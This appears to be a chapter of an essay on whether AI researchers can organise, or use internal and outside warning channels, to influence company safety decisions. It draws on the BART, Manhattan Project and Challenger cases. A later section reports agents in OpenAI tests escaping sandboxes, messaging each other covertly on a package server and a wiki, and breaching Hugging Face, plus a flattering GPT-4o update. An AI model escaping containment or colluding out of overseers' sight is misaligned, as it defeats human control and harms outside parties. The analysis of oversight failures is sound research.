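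In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that occupations compete for jurisdiction, or control over particular kinds of problem. American clergy used to deal with most people's private troubles, but psychiatrists took over much of that work by offering a theory of what caused them. An occupation has to win its claim in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and it needs a body of theory to explain why its members' judgement is better than an outsider's. In AI, the contested problem is whether a model is safe to build or release. Researchers, executives, outside evaluators and regulators all claim a say, but executives usually decide.

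Even an established profession gives its members limited protection, especially when its code is vague. Grace Pierce, a doctor who directed research at the drug company Ortho, objected in 1975 to testing a medicine for infants that contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee who refused to break it, but it ruled against Pierce because the Hippocratic oath didn't clearly forbid the tests.

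### Why salaried scientists and engineers mostly lacked it

William Kornhauser, a sociologist at Berkeley, studied industrial laboratories in *Scientists in Industry* (1962). Scientists wanted to choose their own problems, publish and earn the respect of other scientists, while firms wanted useful results that rivals couldn't see. Kornhauser found that they usually compromised. Firms let scientists publish some of their work and created senior posts for people who didn't want to manage, and scientists accepted that the firm set the goals. Scientists therefore had a lot of freedom in how they worked but little say in what the company did with the results. Many AI researchers have a similar bargain today.

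*The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971), by the historian Edwin Layton, describes how reformers such as Morris Cooke tried, in the early twentieth century, to make American engineering societies put the public before business. They mostly failed. Success for an engineer usually meant becoming a manager, so ambitious engineers learned to see things as the company did, and men from large firms had great influence in the societies. An engineer who asked a society for help against an employer might find that the employer's executives were among its leading members.

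Licensing didn't solve the problem either. Most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so most engineers in industry have never needed a licence.

### How AI researchers compare

| Feature | Doctor or lawyer | AI researcher in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Needed to practise | None |
| Code | Breaking it can end a career | Voluntary; the worst penalty is losing membership of a society |
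| Entry | The profession sets training and exams | Companies hire whom they like, with or without a degree |
| Defence | Established bodies, some of them unions | Small support groups such as AIWI, lawyers who work for free, and a union campaign at DeepMind |

AI researchers can choose to follow the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists. The code tells members to report risks and says it may be necessary to "blow the whistle" if leaders don't act, but it also warns that misguided reports can do harm. No AI company requires its staff to be members.

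American licensing boards began offering an exam for software engineers in 2013. They dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it, because hardly any software job required the licence.

A licence for AI safety researchers would also be hard to base on shared standards, because the field has little agreed theory. A structural engineer can refuse to approve a bridge by citing a load limit that other engineers accept, but nobody has a comparable limit for a model that might escape human control. A licensing body could still enforce narrower rules, such as forbidding members to sign a safety report if they know that managers cut the tests short.

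### The BART engineers

Around 1970, Westinghouse was building an automatic train control system for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the railway serving San Francisco and nearby counties. Holger Hjortsvang, a BART engineer who had spent ten months with Westinghouse's computer group, thought nobody was supervising the project properly. He wrote five memos, and in one he predicted that in full operation a fault would stop a train every three and a half hours. Two colleagues, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, had similar worries. Their managers did little, and warned Blankenzee not to become a "troublemaker", according to Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*.

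In November 1971 the three engineers went in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. De George's conditions would have required them to try an internal channel like this before going public. But Helix gave the story to the press, which Hjortsvang had thought was the worst thing that could happen, according to Friedlander's *The Case of the Three Engineers vs. BART*. The board voted by about ten to two to support management. Managers then worked out who had talked to Helix and, in early March 1972, told the three to resign or be dismissed. They refused, and BART dismissed them without written reasons.

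On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a fault in the control system made a train speed up instead of slowing down. It overran the station at Fremont, injuring several people. Investigators for California's legislature broadly confirmed the engineers' concerns but ignored what had happened to the men who first raised them.

Bruder, a licensed engineer, belonged to the California Society of Professional Engineers and telephoned its president, William Jones, just before the board's vote. Local members investigated and sent a critical report to the state senate, which led to the legislature's inquiry. The society also considered going to court for the three men but never did. That November, some of its officers, including Jones, accused the local members of unethical conduct for criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended them.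 The society then dropped out of the case, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the firms running the project, according to Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*. Layton had described this weakness a year earlier.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) did more, but slowly. The three men had sued BART for $885,000, and in January 1975, nearly three years after the dismissals, IEEE filed a brief in the case. It didn't take sides on the facts, but it urged the court to rule that every engineer's contract contains an unwritten promise to protect the public, so an employer who dismisses an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract. BART offered to settle soon afterwards, reportedly for $75,000. The engineers accepted, partly because they were short of money and partly because they had falsely denied to management being behind Helix's intervention.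 Because the case was settled, the court never ruled on IEEE's argument.

The timing suggests that the brief helped, though BART may have had other reasons to settle. The brief didn't save anyone's job, and according to Unger the engineers needed one to two years to get their careers back on track. In 1978 IEEE set up a procedure for members who suffered for following its code, and in 1996 it opened an ethics hotline, which it closed about a year later.

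### The atomic scientists

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had far more prestige than BART's engineers, but their first protests also failed. On 1 June 1945, a committee advising President Truman decided that the United States should use the bomb on Japan without warning. Ten days later, a group led by the physicist James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory completed *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which called for a demonstration first. Four physicists on the committee's scientific panel, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, rejected the idea.

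Neither group claimed what Abbott calls jurisdiction over the decision, so the officials who held it had little reason to share it. Franck's committee wrote that the project's scientists did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. The Science Panel wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised.

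In July 1945, Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. It went through two other people before reaching Groves, who forwarded it only in August. An official then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

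Secrecy also limited how many people could sign, because many workers didn't know they were making a bomb. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the military stopped the petition as a security risk. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, concludes that officials probably used these lists to retaliate.

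Within months, scientists from the same laboratories helped defeat a bill that the president supported. The May-Johnson bill of October 1945 would have allowed military officers to run a new atomic energy commission in some circumstances. It also set penalties of prison or a fine of up to $100,000 for sharing atomic information. Its sponsor in the House allowed a single day of hearings. Scientists formed associations, lobbied in Washington and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters and a large group of trade unions supported them, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman withdrew his support, and in August 1946 he signed a different bill, sponsored by Senator Brien McMahon, that put civilians in charge.

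The victory was incomplete. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from President and the Bomb, notes that late changes to the bill added harsh penalties for revealing nuclear secrets, and that from the Eisenhower administration onward the military held nearly all the weapons. International control, which many of the scientists cared about most, never happened.

Organisation was only one of the differences between July and October. The war had ended, the public knew about the bomb, and the scientists could return to universities that would employ them whatever Groves thought. They were also defending their own freedom to do research. They weren't united, since Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence thought the May-Johnson bill acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*. But the campaigners had learned to take their case to Congress and the public, and to recruit allies outside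 science.

### Collective action at AI companies

The most successful collective action at an AI company so far was the 2023 campaign to bring back Sam Altman. OpenAI's board dismissed him on Friday 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Nearly all the staff eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman and now regretted it. Altman was back by Wednesday, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

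The letter had nearly everything that makes a threat credible, including almost unanimous support, a job offer for every signer and a demand that the board could meet in a day. But it was hardly a victory for dissent, since the signers sided with the chief executive, Sam Altman. They complained that the directors had said letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued it at $86 billion. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, later said that some staff were afraid of crossing him.

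The staff letter about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, tried to stop the companies from undercutting each other. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse too. The employees thought the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. Nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google had signed when The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* appeared. The total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

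More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. A coalition including labour unions made a similar appeal to Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). In March, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

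Both companies made agreements with the Pentagon despite the employees' letter. OpenAI reached its agreement on 28 February. That day, WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI. Altman said the deal respected both limits, but critics doubted this. In late April, Google let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The signers had made no threats, and those from Google were about 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees. In 2018, Google gave up its Project Maven contract after thousands of staff protested and several resigned.

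### The DeepMind union

The failure of the February letter helps explain why some DeepMind staff want something more permanent than a letter. They began organising after February 2025, when Alphabet dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons. In May 2026, soon after the Pentagon deal, the Communication Workers Union said that 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. That figure excludes staff outside the union, and DeepMind pointed out that there had been no general vote, as Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

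The organisers want Google to end its work for the US and Israeli militaries and to restore the old pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. The ethics body and the right to refuse would give employees some of what a profession has, without a licence.

Google refused to recognise the Communication Workers Union and its partner, Unite, but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. The unions thought Google treated the talks as a formality, which it denies. On 12 November they asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people. Ten days before the application, Google had agreed to let a third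 union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a change in the law, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

If the unions won the ballot, they could press Google over weapons, but Google could decline to discuss them. The company described the unions' request as one to bargain on ["pay, hours and holiday"](Alliance News), and its legal position is that staff can't negotiate over which contracts it takes, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). British law obliges a company to bargain over only those three subjects unless both sides agree to more.

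So far, the clearest concession has followed one person's resignation. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on the union campaign, resigned publicly in October 2026 over the company's military contracts, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). She also revealed that researchers' contracts barred them from criticising DeepMind for life. Google soon said it would ease the terms for new staff, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), and Steinhorn reports that it is considering changes to existing contracts. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement had a similar effect in 2024. Both cases count against the claim that lone dissenters always lose, although each dissenter asked for something the company could easily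 grant.

### When scarce skills give staff power

Employees have power over a company when it can't easily replace them, when their absence would quickly hurt it, and when enough of them act together. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's London staff are so hard to replace that the company worries constantly about people leaving and hasn't laid anyone off in years. Staff elsewhere at Google told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position since 2018.

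The effect of a strike depends on who stops working. Liguori points out that systems such as Gemini and ChatGPT need constant maintenance, so a strike by the people who run them would hurt the companies almost at once. A strike by safety researchers could backfire, because a company might release its next model with less testing. The people who train and run the models therefore have most of the power, but they may not be the ones most worried about the models.

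Whether a threat to leave is likely to work also depends on how much the researchers demand. Suppose that 50 researchers threaten to leave together, that losing them would delay the next model by two months, and that each month of delay costs $1 billion. Losing them would then cost $2 billion, so the company would save money by giving up a $200 million military contract to keep them. But it would lose money by agreeing to pause its research for a year, which would cost $12 billion. This fits the record fairly well, since staff have won changes to contracts and political spending but have not yet made any company leave the AI race.

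If staff at every leading company demanded a pause, each company would lose much less by agreeing than if it paused alone, because its rivals would be pausing too. The employees who asked the US government in July 2026 to help make a slowdown possible relied on the same reasoning, though they made no threats.

Researchers' bargaining power may not last. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that they want to unionise before their employer can claim that AI could replace them.

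### Whose interests would it serve?

Organised experts have often used their power to benefit themselves. Freidson's early work largely criticised doctors. In *Doctoring Together* (1975), his study of a group medical practice, he found that doctors disliked judging each other's work and rarely did much about colleagues who performed badly. The American Medical Association spent much of the twentieth century fighting national health insurance. Economists such as Milton Friedman argued that licensing let doctors limit their numbers and raise their fees. A licensing body for AI researchers might likewise limit their numbers and raise their pay. If senior staff from the largest companies ran it, they could also use it to keep out critics and competitors.

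A union has a similar problem, since it represents what its members want. AI researchers own shares whose value depends on their company doing well, so a union of researchers might bargain hard over pay and never mention safety. Members who care about ethics may also have different concerns. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American staff worry more about extinction than about military contracts, which are the main complaint in London.

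Defenders of organised staff can reply that people acting in their own interest can still benefit the public. The atomic scientists wanted freedom for their own research, and the public got civilian control of nuclear weapons. Union officials also work for the members, not the company, so they can raise a complaint without risking their own jobs. But that helps a dissenter only if the other members are sympathetic. More than nine-tenths of the staff would have disagreed with an OpenAI employee who supported the board in November 2023. The right to refuse projects, which the DeepMind organisers have asked for, would protect such a person better than a majority vote, because each employee could use it alone.

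## Whether warnings raised inside a company reach its decisions

AI companies ask staff to raise concerns internally, which is reasonable only if those warnings can change what the company does. A hotline helps when people are afraid to speak or managers don't pass on bad news, but it can't make executives agree with a warning they have already heard.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of its booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping, and one of the joints leaked. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had been worried about the seals for a year.

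In January 1985, a shuttle launched after several very cold nights, with its seals at about 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, examined the boosters afterwards and found that gas had got past the first of two O-rings. He suspected that cold made the rubber too stiff to seal quickly. On 31 July he wrote to Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, that the result of a seal failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force, but its members complained that they couldn't get the support they needed, and in October one of them, Bob Ebeling, began a memo with the word "HELP!"

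On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers expected the seals to be about 29°F (−2°C) the next morning. In a teleconference, Thiokol, the booster contractor, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster programme, replied: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

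Thiokol's managers asked to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The four managers then voted, without polling the engineers, to recommend launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument.

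Thiokol's engineers had raised their warning through the proper channel, and the company heeded it at first. NASA would not have launched against Thiokol's advice, so the decision depended on four managers whose company needed to keep NASA's business.

### Suppressed engineers or accepted risk

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position on the launch at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. In this familiar account, the engineers knew the truth and the managers overruled them.

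In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a more worrying explanation, which she called the normalization of deviance. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring, which the design didn't allow for. Engineers tested rings with deeper cuts, found that they still sealed, and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with worse damage, they did more analysis and accepted that too. Each decision looked reasonable beside the previous one, and Thiokol's engineers had helped make them.

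On the eve of the Challenger launch, the engineers were contradicting their own earlier conclusions, and their evidence looked weak. They had seen gas get past a seal at 53°F, but also on a flight at 75°F. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness".

Better evidence was available, but nobody at the teleconference put it together. The engineers had compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged seals. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

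Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor Morton Thiokol, testified that NASA normally made contractors prove it was safe to fly, but on the night before the Challenger launch it made the engineers prove it wasn't. The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought the managers were applying their usual rule that engineering claims need numbers. This disagreement matters for AI companies. If Boisjoly was right, managers who kept to the normal burden of proof would have delayed the launch. If Vaughan was right, honest managers who followed every rule could still have approved it, and a hotline for raising concerns would have made no difference.

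Both explanations are probably partly true. Years of accepting damage explain why the case for delay looked weak, but the case for launching at 29°F was at least as weak, since nobody had flown at that temperature. The schedule and the customer's displeasure help explain why the managers chose to launch despite the doubt. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, and investigators found that NASA had learned to accept strikes by pieces of foam in much the same way, despite its reforms after Challenger.

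OpenAI made a similar choice in April 2025, with much lower stakes. Some of its expert testers thought an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company released it because its measurements and trials with users looked good. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said releasing it was the wrong call and promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

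### What hotline records show

The Challenger case is famous because it ended in disaster, and a warning that works usually leaves no disaster to investigate. Records from many companies better represent ordinary internal reporting.

The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained such records from NAVEX, the largest hotline provider, whose reporting tool Anthropic uses. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they analysed more than a million reports from about a thousand listed American companies over more than a decade. They compared how many reports a company received with the lawsuits and government fines it later faced, adjusting for factors such as company size.

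Companies with one standard deviation more hotline reports, roughly the gap between average and clearly heavy use, had about 7 per cent fewer lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20 per cent less in settlements. Stubben and Welch attribute this to managers hearing about problems early enough to fix them before they reach a court.

The study shows only a correlation, since nobody assigned hotlines or reports to companies at random. A well-run company may encourage staff to report and also break the law less often, in which case the reports themselves may do little. The number of reports also depends on both how many problems there are and how willing staff are to report them. Suppose one company has 20 problems and staff report half of them, while another has 100 and staff report a tenth. Both receive ten reports, but the second has 90 problems that its managers may never hear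 about.

The results are also a poor guide to warnings about AI strategy. Most hotline reports concern personnel matters, such as harassment or unfair treatment, and the rest are often about fraud or theft. Executives usually want to know if someone is stealing from the company, but they have much less reason to welcome a report that their release schedule is reckless.

### Why people keep quiet

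Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in consulting, finance and other industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 per cent said they had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reasons were fear of being seen as a complainer and of damaging a relationship. About a quarter thought that speaking up would be pointless, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The study was small, but it suggests that banning retaliation deals with only part of the problem, because no policy can stop a manager from privately thinking that someone is difficult.

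People also censor themselves without having had a bad experience. James Detert and Amy Edmondson described the unspoken rules behind this in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011). Many employees believe that they shouldn't go over their boss's head, embarrass a boss in front of others, or raise a problem without solid data or a solution. The last rule is especially harmful when the problem is new. An AI researcher who notices odd behaviour in a model will seldom have solid data, and nobody will use time and computing power to collect it until someone takes the worry seriously.

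Warnings also get weaker as they move up a company. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If a warning must go through four managers and each has a 70 per cent chance of passing it on, it reaches the top 24 per cent of the time (0.7^4). This loss is the best argument for letting staff take warnings straight to a board.

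A low number of reports is a bad sign as often as a good one. In a 1996 study of hospital wards, Edmondson expected the better-led teams to make fewer mistakes with medicines. Their records showed more mistakes, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit to them.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models were working as agents, which can take actions on a computer by themselves, in isolated environments called sandboxes. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They left each other messages on a server that stored software packages, used flaws in that server to reach the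 internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

In October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The Democrats complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out when it answered Casar's earlier questions about a breach (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*).

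OpenAI's own findings suggest that the two employees had identified the right gap, and that the company already had most of what it needed to close it. On many training runs and most internal coding, OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage, but it acknowledged that they didn't run on these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitors after studying what the agents had done.

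The reported reason for refusing monitoring was speed, but the breach delayed OpenAI far more than monitoring would have. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI's staff also missed several chances to stop the agents during the tests, as the timeline in OpenAI's technical report shows:

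| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response didn't grasp the message board's significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network; responders traced this to the tests and found the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't required |
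| 5 July | Responders found that someone had administrator control of the package server | They took it offline and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | They stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Most of this fits Vaughan's explanation better than the story of suppressed engineers. Nobody is reported to have silenced the on-call staff in June. They knew about the message board and judged that the run could continue. According to Senator Blumenthal's letter to Altman (2026), an unnamed employee told Time magazine that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. People who have seen many small escapes may well stop treating another one as an emergency.

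How OpenAI classified the problem also mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue. The July responders accordingly fixed a compromised server but didn't ask why the models kept trying to get out. About two days after the server was rebuilt, agents used it to reach the internet again.

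By contrast, executives heard and understood the two employees' warning, then rejected it and gave a reason, as OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns allows.

OpenAI's new rules deal mainly with the failures lower down. The company is defining which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as Boisjoly thought it should. By 18 November, the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But these rules cover the behaviour of models, so an employee who thinks the schedule leaves too little time for testing still has to persuade the people who set it.

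OpenAI's handling of ordinary security shows signs of the same problem. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cited five people who said that staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and two people told Reuters that the company had begun to change its approach. These accounts show that access to the board wasn't enough for these employees, but they can't show how often OpenAI's leaders listen, because employees whose warnings succeeded have less reason to talk to reporters.

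### Outside evaluators as a third route

An outside evaluator gives researchers an option between reporting to a manager and going to the press. The evaluator can review confidential evidence, interview people, and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets behind it. It also doesn't have to defend the company's earlier decisions. In practice, though, evaluators have seen only what companies chose to show them, and no evaluator could order a company to stop.

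METR had warned the companies in general terms before the breach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). OpenAI still ran its July tests without the monitors.

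Evaluators who only test a model can also miss what it is doing inside the company. On 26 June, the day METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the breach, agents took administrator control of OpenAI's package server. METR was testing the model over a remote connection, so it could not see this. It had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what it published.

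After the breach, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, investigate at its offices for six days. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The investigators wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, apart from redactions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

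The bigger limitation was the period they could study. Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had allowed data on only one week. Wijk and colleagues gave the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, nearly three weeks, which is hard to reconcile with Blumenthal's account. Under either account, the period left out much of what had happened in May and June. Casar (2026) noted that METR had left open whether the breach was part of a broader pattern.

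OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German wiki and used it to communicate, and outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts there. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). An internal channel had therefore carried the information to at least some staff but not to the public. An evaluator with a broader remit and the freedom to question those employees might have made it public sooner.

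According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR has to ask for this access because it lacks the subpoena power that American air-crash investigators have.

On 12 September, Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Later that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with an independent evaluator, a promise that President Trump called "morally binding" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Two days later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and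 Balesni asked the company to honour Altman's commitment and to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups.

OpenAI went ahead with part of it, through the November programme that hosts Apollo and three other organisations. It is too early to judge what the visitors will find. The arrangement will be much less useful if staff think talking to the visitors is dangerous, because evaluators who don't know where to look depend heavily on employees to tell them.

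### Evidence that a channel works

The useful test of whether internal warnings reach a company's decisions is whether warnings that turn out to be right change those decisions more often than warnings that turn out to be wrong. Counting reports isn't enough. Listing disasters that someone predicted isn't enough either, because staff at a large company raise many worries, and after almost any accident somebody can point to an earlier warning.

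Suppose staff raise 100 safety concerns in a year, ten of them are right, and the company acts on 20. If it chose those 20 at random, it would act on about two of the ten correct warnings. The process for raising concerns would be working if the company acted on eight of the ten, but would be no better than random selection if it acted on two. Finding out which warnings were right is hard, but the company can test narrow ones, such as a claim that monitors would miss a certain kind of escape.

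Several other kinds of evidence would help:

- **Decisions that changed.** A company could publish how many launches or training runs it delayed because of an employee's concern, and how many concerns executives overruled.
- **Searches after an incident.** An outside investigator could look for earlier warnings and record who received them and why they did or didn't act. OpenAI's technical report traces the security alerts in detail but doesn't discuss the two employees' reported warnings.
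- **Anonymous surveys.** Asking staff whether they had seen a serious problem, and whether they reported it, would show how much a hotline's figures leave out.
- **Drills.** An evaluator could arrange for someone to report a realistic but invented danger, and time how long it took to reach a person who could stop the work.

In September, Blumenthal asked OpenAI when its board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had ever rejected one of the committee's recommendations. The answers would show whether the committee had tried to change anything and, if so, what happened, without revealing trade secrets.

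## What public warnings achieved in other industries

Employees who can't get their company to act on a concern can take it to a regulator, a court or the press. People in finance, tobacco and social media have long done this. Some of their warnings helped change laws and cost companies billions of dollars, but nearly all of those were about harm that had already happened.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

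In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits and removed those that judges dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud.

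Someone other than the company itself exposed 152 of the cases. Employees exposed 17 per cent of these, a larger share than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 per cent each, auditors about 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) only 7 per cent. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24 per cent.

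Dyck and colleagues credit only whoever first made each fraud public. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, became famous for warning its chairman about false accounting, but they credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal. Some journalists may also have had secret tips from staff. The 17 per cent figure therefore probably understates employees' role in exposing fraud. But the sample contains only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many employees gave warnings that nobody acted on.

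Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. The law applies to much of healthcare because companies there bill public programmes. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent in other industries, and those who won rewards received $46.7 million on average. The rewards don't seem to have attracted baseless accusations, since frivolous lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere. These percentages rest on only 27 employee cases, but the difference remained after adjustment for regulation and layers of management.

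Legal protection seemed to achieve less. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened safeguards for employees who report fraud at listed companies, yet employees' share of detections then fell from 18 to 13 per cent. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the safeguards had encouraged employees to come forward. Meanwhile, however, the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent. If auditors had exposed more frauds and everyone else the same number as before, the employees' share would still have fallen to about 14.5 per cent. The figures therefore suggest that the law did little to encourage reporting, but not that it discouraged it.

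In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. An AI researcher who objects to a reckless launch would run similar risks, usually with no prospect of a reward, because such rewards are a share of money the government recovers.

### Whether companies change their conduct

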